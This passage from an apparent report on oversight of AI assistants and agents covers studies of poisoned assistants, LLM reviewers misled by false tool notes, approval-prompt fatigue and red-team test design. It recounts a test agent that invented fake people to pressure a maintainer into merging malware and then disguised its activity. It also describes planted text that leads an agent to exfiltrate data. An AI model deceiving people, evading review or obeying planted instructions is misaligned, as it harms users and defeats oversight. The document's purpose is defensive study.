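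In both experiments the assistants' mistakes were accidental. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tested something closer to an attack. Thirty professional developers completed three programming tasks, and some of the developers used assistants that the researchers had altered to suggest insecure code. Those with an altered chat assistant were more likely to include insecure code than those with a code-completion tool or no tool. The groups were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But many of the developers accepted the assistant's suggestions even though they were working in their own field, which the technical professionals in Li and colleagues' study often were not.

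AI can affect code review even when its comments are correct. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2025), Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues had 29 experts review programs, some of them starting from a review written by a language model. Those who started from the model's review judged most of the issues it raised to be valid, and they tended to concentrate on the places it pointed out instead of looking for further problems. They found more minor issues than experts who worked unaided, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time.

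These reviewers were at risk of omission errors, like the breast-screening readers who looked less often at cancers that the AI had not marked. An adversary who could influence the model's review might keep reviewers busy with a list of real but trivial problems elsewhere in the program, without needing the model to defend the bad code. The experiment did not test this.

### When the reviewer is a model

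An organisation that doubts its human reviewers are paying attention might give the job to another AI system, which does not get tired or have a queue to clear. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) tested how critically such a reviewer treats another tool's output.

Researchers asked language models whether functions written in C and C++ contained a security flaw. The functions came in pairs, one with a known flaw and one in which developers had fixed it. The models usually also saw notes from a static analyser, a program that examines code without running it. Some of the notes were deliberately false. These were either false assurances that a missing safety check was present or false alarms that an existing check was missing. The models could have refuted either kind by reading the function.

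Liu and Gao compared the false notes with true notes about the same operations, so any difference came from whether the notes were true rather than from having notes at all.

| Model | Flawed functions caught: true notes | Flawed functions caught: false assurances | Fixed functions cleared: true notes | Fixed functions cleared: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
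| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

With true notes, deepseek-chat caught 62 of 83 flawed functions. With false assurances, it missed ten of those 62 and caught one it had previously missed. False alarms instead made it more accurate on fixed functions. The drop for deepseek-v4-pro looks larger, but it is based on only 29 functions and could be due to chance.

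Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced the share of flaws that four of them caught, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy for any of the 11 models.

The models' answers suggest that this happens because a claim that a check is missing leads the model to look at that line, where it usually finds the check, while a claim that a check is present gives it a reason not to look. In its answers, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the sets of notes with false alarms and 28% of those with false assurances.

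When asked in a separate step to check each claim against the code, deepseek-chat refuted 76% of false assurances and 79% of false alarms. Assurances were still somewhat harder to refute, since the model has to establish that something is absent. It refuted every false claim about a function in 36 of 57 cases for assurances and 48 of 57 for alarms. But most of the gap in the original audits seems to have arisen because the model didn't check the claims. Skitka's students made the same kind of error when they stopped watching gauges that were on the screen in front of them.

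In the table, qwen-plus appears immune because it called most functions vulnerable. It cleared only 31% of the fixed functions when the notes were true, so a team that used it would spend much of its time on flaws that did not exist. On a later set of functions, qwen-plus too dropped 11 points when it was given false assurances.

Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. On flawed functions with false assurances, one instruction that presented the assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 64% to 82%. When Liu and Gao repeated the test on new code, accuracy rose from 38% to 45%, which could easily be chance. Printing a false note together with the line of code that contradicted it made no difference.

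A separate checking step worked better. One call to the model checked each claim, and a second judged the function with a list of the refuted claims. On new code, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66% without reducing it when the notes were true. For qwen-plus, the gain was half as large and could have been due to chance.

The study has limits that matter for security teams. All 11 models came from four Chinese developers, so it doesn't cover the OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models that many organisations use. The functions were short, and Liu and Gao wrote the analyser and its errors themselves. Each model also judged one function at a time with no memory of earlier notes, so the finding that false alarms do little harm may not apply to people, who can learn to ignore a tool that keeps raising them.

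Studies using real adversarial text have had mixed results. Liu and Gao cite a 2026 study in which Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions of proposed code changes and, after refining them, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems in production use. Liu and Gao also cite Thornton, who found that misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models in a test of 100 samples. The two results are compatible if success depends on the kind of text and the effort behind it. An organisation should not count on an AI reviewer to resist an adversary who can keep trying.

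These results make a model a poor independent check when it reads another tool's conclusions. If a second model reviews an assistant's report that an alert is harmless, it receives the kind of claim that Liu and Gao's models were least likely to examine. Asking the reviewer to test each claim against the original log should help more than switching to a different model or a human reviewer.

### An agent that pressed for approval

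In July 2026, an AI agent tried to get malicious code past a human reviewer and failed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had been testing how well models could solve a cybersecurity challenge, and it published its own account of the incident in August (*Incident Report*, 2026).

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with several models. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet and turned off the developers' misuse filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

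In the most serious case, an agent proposed a malicious change to a public open-source project. It then invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. AISI had not told the agent to deceive anyone. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the runs.

According to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management (2026), the warning came from Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, who came across the proposed change and wrote on the project's page that it contained hidden malware. The agent replied from one account that the change was harmless, and used a second account, in the name of an engineer in Germany, to agree. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to confirm his suspicions, then stood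 by his warning. The maintainer eventually agreed with him and rejected the change "for security reasons".

Reuters could not reach the maintainer, so nobody knows whether they would have caught the code without Demir. That makes it hard to count the incident as a success for routine review.

The situation favoured the people in several ways. They could examine the code, and no argument on the project's page could change what it did. AISI reports that a member of the public who suspected the code opened it in a secure, isolated environment, a check the agent could not influence. The maintainer also lost little by refusing a stranger's contribution. An analyst with forty alerts waiting, whose employer chose the assistant, has stronger reasons to accept its advice.

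Demir's second opinion also came from an AI system, a chatbot. The chatbot was right, but if it had wrongly described the code as safe, he might have withdrawn the warning.

The incident also differs from the attacks in the other studies because the agent was itself the deceiver and approached its targets as a stranger, rather than being a trusted assistant that someone had manipulated. The case shows that people can resist invented experts and detailed counterarguments when they can check the evidence themselves, but it is weaker evidence of how they would respond to the same claims from a tool they use every day.

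AISI is careful not to generalise from a few events under unusual test conditions, and it cannot yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. It warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". After Demir challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. A reviewer who refuses such a request may therefore get it again from someone who appears to be a different person.

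## Approval requests from AI agents

Unlike the maintainer in the AISI incident, who judged one change from a stranger, a developer who works with a coding agent may judge dozens or hundreds of requests a day, all from a tool they chose to use. Agents ask before acting because reviewing only the finished work may be too late. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces.

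### What an approval request assumes

An approval request has four steps, and each protects the user only if an assumption holds.

| Step | What the protection assumes |
|---|---|
| The agent proposes an action | Every action that could do serious harm triggers a request |
| Software describes the action | The description is true and includes whatever would make the action harmful |
| A person accepts or refuses | The person reads the request, can judge it and is free to refuse |
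| The action runs | The action that runs is the one the person approved |

Many harmful actions would trigger no approval request, because users turn these requests off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 62% of users of its coding agent, Claude Code, have at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which control the computer directly. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

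Approval requests often leave out important information about the action. Most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a set-up script. The request looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

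Researchers have also shown that an adversary can make the description given to the approver differ from the action that runs.

Descriptions can be wrong by accident too. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The most frequent error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it had done. In one case, the agent's activity list gave 4 July as the start of a trip, but the screenshot showed 9 July selected.

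The software should therefore derive the description from the action itself, including the exact file and recipient, not from the agent's account of it. If the action changes after approval, the software should ask again. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar rule that Anthropic applies to an automated checker that can stand in for the human approver. The checker sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. The checker did worse in tests when it could also read the explanations and the material the agent had retrieved.

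### Why attention declines

If an agent makes 100 requests an hour, a reviewer who does nothing else has 36 seconds for each. A reviewer who can spend only ten minutes of that hour on them has six seconds for each.

Even a reviewer with enough time tends to look less carefully after approving 200 requests in a row without trouble, like the people who searched luggage images in which tools were rare. Checking can also take far more effort than approving. To judge the request to run a script, the reviewer has to open the script and understand it, but approving it takes one keystroke.

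The reviewer usually wants the task finished as well, and a refusal stops work that they asked for, perhaps with a deadline approaching. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They found that scrutiny varied with time pressure, trust, the importance of the task and the consequences of the action. They warn designers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the user may just be tired.

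Of 16 people screened for a study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used the "Always Allow" button simply to make prompts go away. That button also stops later prompts, so one impatient click can leave the user unprotected for months.

### What approval rates show

Anthropic has published more about users' approval habits than most AI developers have. It reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code. In an earlier post, it reported 93%.

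Careful and careless users can both have high approval rates. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful. A perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of requests, only 0.1 percentage points fewer than someone who approved them all without reading them. Even a reviewer who refuses 3% could be refusing all the harmful requests or none of them. To tell careful reviewers from careless ones, researchers need test requests that they already know are harmful or harmless.

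Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, so they don't approve everything automatically. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so the rejection rate is weak evidence of whether they would recognise a dangerous command.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with a known right answer. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

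This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, although it has weaknesses. The testers worked in a test environment with no project of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Testers who reached 50 prompts may also have clicked faster from the start, so repetition may not explain the whole decline. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

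Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people who approve nothing in advance have to interrupt if they want to change anything. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). Neither is specifically a safety concern. Interruptions also come after the agent has started work, so they can't stop an email it has already sent.

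### Showing the reviewer the consequence

Better approval prompts might help people use their attention better. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless until the reviewer knows what came before. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Midway through the task, planted text leads the agent to put raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

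The researchers built an interface called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It shows the user's original restriction, the exact pending action and a sentence that connects that action to earlier events, such as "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer can view those earlier events. A separate monitor records what the agent does and traces where each file came from, without relying on what the agent reports.

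Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four interfaces, with 20 people on each. Every participant judged six harmful and six legitimate requests, so there were 120 decisions on harmful requests and 120 on legitimate ones for each interface.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 66 (55.0%) | 110 (91.7%) | 16.3 seconds |
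| Exact details of the action | 52 (43.3%) | 108 (90.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 39 (32.5%) | 105 (87.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 29 (24.2%) | 103 (85.8%) | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the evidence. Compared with the short description, the log led to 27 fewer harmful approvals and the ledger to 37 fewer. It is uncertain whether the ledger's arrangement adds any benefit over the log. After statistical adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either interface.

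At 100 requests an hour, a reviewer has 36 seconds for each decision. The median decision took longer than that with the full log. With the ledger it took less, but a reviewer would still need nearly the whole hour to get through them all.

Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, which probably kept people suspicious. Reviewers with the ledger refused about 14% of legitimate requests. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, a reviewer with the same error rates would refuse about 1,400 legitimate requests out of 10,000 and still approve two or three of the ten harmful ones. Few people would keep refusing that many requests, and as they became less suspicious, they would probably approve more of the harmful ones.

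Every consequence statement in the experiment was also correct. In a separate test without people, the monitor raised an alert for 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias the ledger is meant to reduce, and call for a study in which reviewers see such summaries.

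The monitor may be more valuable than the screen. When it could block actions by itself, the number of attacked runs with harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 with one small language model, and from 58 to 7 with another. Each model also completed four fewer legitimate tasks out of 120.

### How often an agent should ask

Zhou and colleagues treat the timing of requests as a way to save time. At the CHI 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, they presented a model that determines when an agent should stop during a long task and ask the user to confirm its work so far.

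The eight people in their first study usually confirmed the agent's result if it looked right. If it looked wrong, they searched the steps for the first error, told the agent how to correct it and waited for it to redo the rest. Checking after every step takes too much time, while checking only at the end risks a long search and a lot of repeated work.

Suppose the user last confirmed the work at step i, the next check comes after step j, and each step succeeds with probability p. The chance that every step in between is right is p^(j − i). The chance that the first error occurs at step m is p^(m − i − 1) × (1 − p). The expected time to finish the task is then the sum of three parts:

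- the time to confirm step j
- the chance that there is no error × the expected time to finish from step j
- for each step m between the checks, the chance that the first error is there × the time to find it, correct it, redo the affected steps and finish from there

The program works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule with the lowest total, and each step can have a different chance of success. In one five-step example, the first two steps each succeed 70% of the time and the other three 85% or 90%. Once the user has confirmed step one, the best schedule is to check after steps two and three, then run steps four and five without a check between them.

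In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images or played a cooking game. Tasks took an average of 229 seconds with the model's schedule, 13.54% less than the 265 seconds they took when people checked only at the end. Thirty-nine participants preferred the intermediate checks.

The saving came mainly from early errors, where total time fell by about 29%. Total time fell by about 2% for errors in the middle, and the extra checks increased it by 4.5% for late errors. Six of each participant's seven trials contained an error, so the average saving would be different with a more reliable agent. The experiment also compared the model only with a single check at the end, so a simple rule such as checking halfway might have worked just as well.

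This schedule isn't suitable as a security control without changes. The underlying model counts only time, so sending confidential data to the wrong person counts only as the minutes needed to redo the step. It estimates the chance of error from the agent's ordinary record, which contains no information about an attack on one chosen step. It also schedules fewer checks as the agent becomes more reliable.

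The model also treats every step before a successful check as correct. If the user in the invoice example had confirmed the work just after the agent created the file, without noticing the raw data in it, the model would never have prompted them to recheck the file. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include other factors, such as money and risk, and require a check before high-stakes actions no matter how accurate the agent seems.

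### Supervising an agent on manipulative web pages

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, another CHI 2026 study, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested supervision on web pages designed to manipulate the user. They built shopping, social media and video sites with 16 manipulative designs, such as pre-ticked consent boxes and false claims of scarcity. Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator, a web-browsing agent, on another eight.

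Participants supervised a video recording of an agent. They could pause the video, let it play to show approval, or skip it to show disagreement. The researchers did not tell them that the study was about manipulation.

In Tang and colleagues' results, people fell for the deceptive design less often with supervision in ten of 16 tasks, although they report 14. Avoidance was 100% with and without supervision in four tasks and fell with supervision in two. It rose from 33.3% to 80.0% for consent boxes ticked in advance, but fell from 40.0% to 25.0% for pages that made registration look compulsory. About a dozen people or fewer did each task in each condition, so one or two people could account for some of the differences.

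Averaged across the 16 tasks, people avoided 72% of the designs when working alone and 85% when supervising an agent. This compares supervisors with people who had no agent, so it doesn't show how much a person improves on an agent working alone. In the researchers' earlier tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the designs by itself and tended to stop and ask the user about the other five. Supervisors avoided those 11 about 98% of the time on average, but the other five only 54% of the time.

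Participants also looked at less when they supervised the agent. They reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected. Thirteen said they had to guess why the agent had made a choice, and eight said they switched between its written plan and the live page and often missed actions while doing so.

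Participants sometimes avoided the design out of caution rather than because they detected it. They often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, and the researchers counted this as avoidance even if the participant had not recognised the design. Stopping is a sensible response to doubt, but an employee who has to finish the purchase can't stop every time.

### Whether agents erode the skills that oversight needs

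Better design might solve the problems with prompts and timing, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that using agents also makes reviewers less capable: "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's point that control-room operators lose skills to people who approve an agent's steps faster than they can follow them.

They add that training could make this worse. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' reactions. If they count approval as success, and tired people approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, a model may learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans without any developer intending it. These would weaken the next reviewer's scrutiny further.

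Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must authorise while a plan is running, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The second is that better explanations and logs will help. They partly agree, but say that a reviewer must still be alert enough to use them. The third is that better-aligned models will make oversight unnecessary. They reply that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users would reward the wrong behaviour.

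The paper presents no new data, and some parts of its argument are better supported than others. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim that people lose attention within a session. The evidence that they lose skills over months or years is weaker. For example, the fall in adenoma detection at the Polish colonoscopy centres was observed without a randomised comparison. Mitchell and colleagues call the training loop a potential one and cite no case of it happening.

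The rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users suggests that many still follow the work, which is some evidence against a general decline. It doesn't show whether they would recognise a dangerous command. People have also adapted to agents partly by switching approval requests off, which is not the kind of adaptation the objection relies on.

### Keeping approval for rare, irreversible actions

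One response is to ask people for approval less often and save their attention for actions that nobody can undo. A developer who wrongly approves an edit to a file can restore the old version, but an email to a customer can't be taken back, so any mistake has to be caught before the email is sent.

Irreversible actions seem to be uncommon. Anthropic estimated that they made up only 0.8% of agents' actions through its public API. If the same share applied to permission requests, a reviewer handling 100 an hour would see about one irreversible action an hour and could spend several minutes on it. The true share among permission requests is probably higher, because agents do much of their routine work, such as reading files, without asking. The estimate also depends on Claude's classification of the actions.

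Asking for approval less often can also make each request more worth reading. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 80 are irreversible, and two of those 80 are harmful. One request in 5,000 is harmful if the agent asks about every action, compared with one in 40 if it asks only about the irreversible ones, so the reviewer has much more reason to stay alert.

Software can check much of the rest. In Anthropic's experiment, its automated checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that testers saw, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The checker did less well at judging what a user had agreed to. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Users know best what they agreed to, which is a strong reason to ask them when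 a mistake would be permanent. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

Letting users write rules in advance is a less promising alternative. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with 113 people who supervised a simulated day of agent actions. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results, the users' own rules blocked less overreach than approval of each action or automated review. Participants had explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions that went ahead.

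The main weakness of selective approval is that something has to decide which actions are irreversible. An adversary who can make a harmful action look routine avoids the human check. For example, sending a file to an approved auditor may look routine, but nobody can recall the data afterwards. The decision about which actions need approval, like the description the reviewer sees, therefore has to be based on the recorded action and the history of the files involved. When that record is incomplete, the system should ask a person for approval and tell them what is missing.

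## Testing the person and the AI together

To find out how its analysts would respond if an outsider manipulated its AI assistant, an organisation has to show them manipulated output and record what they decide. It can't learn this from approval rates or from experiments on other organisations' staff. Allahbakhsh and colleagues propose a six-step procedure that covers the technical part of such a test in detail but leaves the human part to future research. Experimental psychology and airport security offer methods for that part.

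### From an objective to evidence

| Step | What the tester does | In the security operations centre |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Writes down an outcome that must hold, precisely enough to test | Nobody downgrades, closes or fails to escalate a serious incident without sufficient evidence and an analyst's confirmation |
| Behaviour | Lists the AI outputs and actions that affect the outcome | Summaries, severity ratings, rankings, closure recommendations |
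| Influence surfaces | Lists what the adversary in the threat model can reach | Outside text that the assistant reads during an investigation |
| Failure criteria | Decides in advance what counts as a violation | A serious incident rated below the escalation threshold, or a summary without the signs of intrusion |
| Scenarios | Runs the system repeatedly, with and without adversarial material | The same alert with and without planted text |
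| Evidence | Documents the path from the adversary's action to the failed objective | How often the planted text changed the output, and what happened to the ticket |

An objective such as "the assistant should be trustworthy" is too vague to test, because no result could show that the assistant had failed it. The failure criteria also need grades of severity. A wrong but harmless output is a minor deviation, one that misleads a user but has easily reversed effects is more serious, and one that delays the response to an intrusion is worse still.

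Each scenario starts with a baseline run, in which the assistant handles the alert without any adversarial material. If it doesn't recognise the incident as serious even then, the tester can't attribute a low rating in later runs to the attack. The tester then adds the material and runs the alert many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. For each run, the tester records the versions of the model and its instructions, the documents it retrieved, its permissions, its output and the final state of the ticket.

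Allahbakhsh and colleagues list the number of runs needed as an open problem, but ordinary statistics give a minimum. If an attack fails in all of 20 runs, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%. If it fails in all of 100, the rate could still be as high as about 3%, which may be too high for an assistant that handles thousands of incidents.

When a person is part of the workflow, Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the report to document how the AI output affected that person's judgement, but they offer no way to measure this effect. They call for research on how to test joint decisions by people and AI under adversarial influence, and how to measure manipulation of attention or trust.

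### Comparing analysts in three conditions

A test of the analysts needs to compare how they perform alone, with normal AI output and with manipulated AI output. The difference in performance between normal and manipulated output measures the effect of the attack. Comparing performance with manipulated output to performance alone shows whether a manipulated assistant is worse than none.

The incidents have to be the same in all three conditions, since otherwise the ones with manipulated output might be harder. But an analyst who judged the same incident three times would remember it. The tester can avoid this by rotating the versions among analysts, so that one sees an incident with no AI output, a second sees it with normal output and a third with manipulated output.

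Analysts should know that the assistant can be wrong, as they should at work. They should not know which outputs the testers have manipulated, or how many. Ideally the person running the session doesn't know either, because a pause or a change of tone could give it away. The test also needs plenty of harmless incidents, so that an analyst who escalates everything doesn't get a perfect score.

The manipulated outputs should be a random sample of those the assistant produced in the technical test. If the testers wrote their own, as the researchers did in Qazi's trial, or picked the most convincing ones, they could not combine the results of the technical test with those of the human test.

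Analysts can work in a copy of the ticketing system that displays saved outputs, which keeps the test away from live systems. They should have their usual access to the original logs and a queue of the usual length, because both affect whether they check the outputs. But they can't ask follow-up questions about a saved output. At work, an analyst might ask the assistant where a claim came from, and the answer might expose the manipulation or falsely reassure the analyst.

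### An invented test of the security assistant

Suppose 12 analysts take part in a test with 60 serious incidents. Each incident comes up once in each of the three conditions, so every analyst judges 15, five per condition. Every analyst also judges 45 harmless incidents, 15 alone and 30 with normal AI output.

| Condition | Serious incidents escalated | Serious incidents missed |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 51 of 60 (85%) | 9 |
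| Normal AI output | 57 of 60 (95%) | 3 |
| Manipulated AI output | 39 of 60 (65%) | 21 |

Manipulation lowered the escalation rate by 30 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17 to 43. About 10 of those points come from losing the assistant's help, since the rate was 85% for analysts working alone. The other 20 come from analysts being misled, though this estimate is less precise, with an interval of about 5 to 35 points.

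These intervals treat every decision as independent, which is too simple because each analyst made five decisions in each condition. The 39 correct escalations might mean that every analyst misses about one manipulated case in three, or that seven analysts caught all five of theirs while the other five caught only 4 of 25 between them. If the second is true, an attack's success would depend mainly on who was on shift, and testing a different group of 12 could give a very different answer. The testers should therefore report the results for each analyst, without names, and use a statistical model that allows for differences among analysts and incidents.

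The 30-point fall applies only when the adversary has managed to change the output. Suppose that in the technical test, planted text changed it in 40 of 100 attempts. In those cases analysts miss 35% of serious incidents, and in the rest they miss the usual 5%. The share of attempts that end in a missed incident is then

0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.17

An attempted attack therefore raises the chance of a missed incident from 5% to 17%. With only 100 technical runs and 60 decisions per condition, the 95% interval for this 12-point increase is roughly 6 to 18 points.

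The calculation assumes that the attack's success is unrelated to how hard the incident is for a person. But the planted text may work best on ambiguous incidents, where neither the assistant nor the analyst has much evidence to weigh against it. If analysts would miss half of those, the total rises to 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 23%. Using manipulated outputs from real runs of the same incidents reduces this problem.

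It also assumes that a failed attempt doesn't affect the analyst. But strange text in a log might make the analyst suspicious even if the assistant ignored it, and the analyst might warn colleagues. Later attempts would then be less likely to succeed, so multiplying 17% by the number of attempts could overstate the danger from a persistent adversary.

### How the analysts change the verdict

Allahbakhsh and colleagues distinguish five outcomes of a test. For each outcome, the table shows a result of the invented test that would lead to it, if the test counts a violation only when the objective fails.

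| Verdict | Result that would lead to it |
|---|---|
| Confirmed penetration | Planted text often changes the output, and analysts then miss 35% of serious incidents instead of 5% |
| Conditional penetration | Analysts miss more incidents only in a particular set-up, such as when the original log is not on their screen |
| Behavioural susceptibility | Planted text changes the output, but analysts still escalate every serious incident |
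| Non-security model failure | The assistant underrates incidents just as often without planted text |
| No observed penetration | Planted text never changes the output |

If the analysts had escalated all 60 incidents despite the manipulated output, the verdict would have changed from confirmed penetration to behavioural susceptibility. A test of the assistant's output alone would have given the same 40% in both cases.

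A perfect score would not prove that the analysts are a reliable safeguard. With no misses in 60 decisions, their true miss rate on manipulated output could still be about 5%, so an adversary who changes the output in 40% of attempts might succeed in 2% of them. The result would also apply only to these analysts under this workload. A tired night shift with twice as many alerts might miss manipulated output that these analysts caught.

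A verdict of conditional penetration is often the most useful, because it identifies a circumstance that the organisation can change. To reach it, the testers have to vary that circumstance deliberately. For example, they could show half the analysts the original log beside the summary and make the other half open it in another system. If they only observed that analysts who opened the log did better, that might be because careful analysts open more logs.

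The results also help the centre decide whether to keep the assistant. In the invented test, analysts working alone missed 15% of serious incidents. With the assistant, they would miss 5% when no attack was attempted and 17% when one was. Attackers would therefore have to target more than four fifths of all serious incidents before analysts did worse on average with the assistant than alone. The centre should probably keep the assistant despite its confirmed weakness.

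### Whether analysts are more discerning or only more suspicious

Besides recording escalations, testers can ask analysts to flag any output that seems wrong or manipulated. Let H be the share of manipulated outputs they flag and F the share of sound outputs they flag.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two things that affect both shares. One is how well people can tell manipulated output from sound output. The other is how much evidence they want before they flag anything. The standard measures are

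d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal distribution, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% becomes 0, and a share of 84% becomes about 1. A larger d′ means better discrimination, and a d′ of zero means the analysts are guessing. They are reluctant to flag when c is positive and flag readily when it is negative.

Suppose analysts in the invented test flagged 36 of the 60 manipulated outputs and 42 of the 420 sound ones, so that H is 0.60 and F is 0.10. The centre then warns its staff about manipulation and repeats the test with new incidents. This time they flag 48 of the manipulated outputs and 126 of the sound ones, so H rises to 0.80 and F to 0.30. A manager who looked only at H might report this as an improvement.

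| | H | F | d′ | c | Correct flags if 1 output in 1,000 is manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.53 | 0.51 | 0.6% |
| After the warning | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.37 | −0.16 | 0.3% |

According to d′, the analysts became more suspicious and no better at recognising manipulation.

However, the conclusion depends on d′, which assumes that manipulated and sound outputs vary equally in how suspicious they look. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* (Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger, 2019) tested this assumption on airport security officers. In one experiment, 31 officers inspected 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. They made some decisions normally and others under an instruction to reject bags more readily. Their ability to detect prohibited items should have stayed the same, but d′ fell when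 they rejected more bags.

Prohibited items may vary in difficulty more than harmless bags do, since some are obvious and others hard to see. An alternative measure, d_a, allows for this:

d_a = √(2 / (1 + s²)) × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

The number s is the spread of the harmless cases divided by the spread of the dangerous ones. With s at 0.6, as earlier studies of baggage screening had suggested, d_a stayed constant when the officers changed how readily they rejected bags. In a second experiment with 124 officers, Sterchi and colleagues estimated s at 0.5. They recommend calculating d_a with that value alongside d′.

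The choice affects the result of the invented test. With s at 0.6, d_a rises from 1.24 to 1.40, and with s at 0.5 it rises from 1.13 to 1.40, so by this measure the warning improved discrimination somewhat. Manipulated summaries probably vary in difficulty too, because some contain a glaring contradiction and others a single plausible omission, but their spread may not match that of guns and knives in luggage. Testers can estimate s by asking analysts how confident they are in each judgement. Until then, they should report both measures and not claim that the warning helped or failed.

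The last column of the table shows a separate problem that neither measure addresses. Suppose ten of 10,000 outputs are manipulated. Before the warning, the analysts flag six of those ten, along with 999 sound outputs. After the warning, they flag eight, along with 2,997 sound outputs. Someone has to investigate about 2,000 more false flags to catch two more attacks. That may be worthwhile if a missed attack would do serious harm and a second look takes little time.

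### Measures of appropriate reliance

Researchers who study how people use AI advice have their own measures, which are useful for finding out why analysts missed an incident. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and found no agreed way to measure this.

Sixteen of the 22 studies reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, and eight reported how often people agreed with the AI. Neither measure distinguishes an analyst who checks the AI's advice and follows it when it is good from one who follows all of it.

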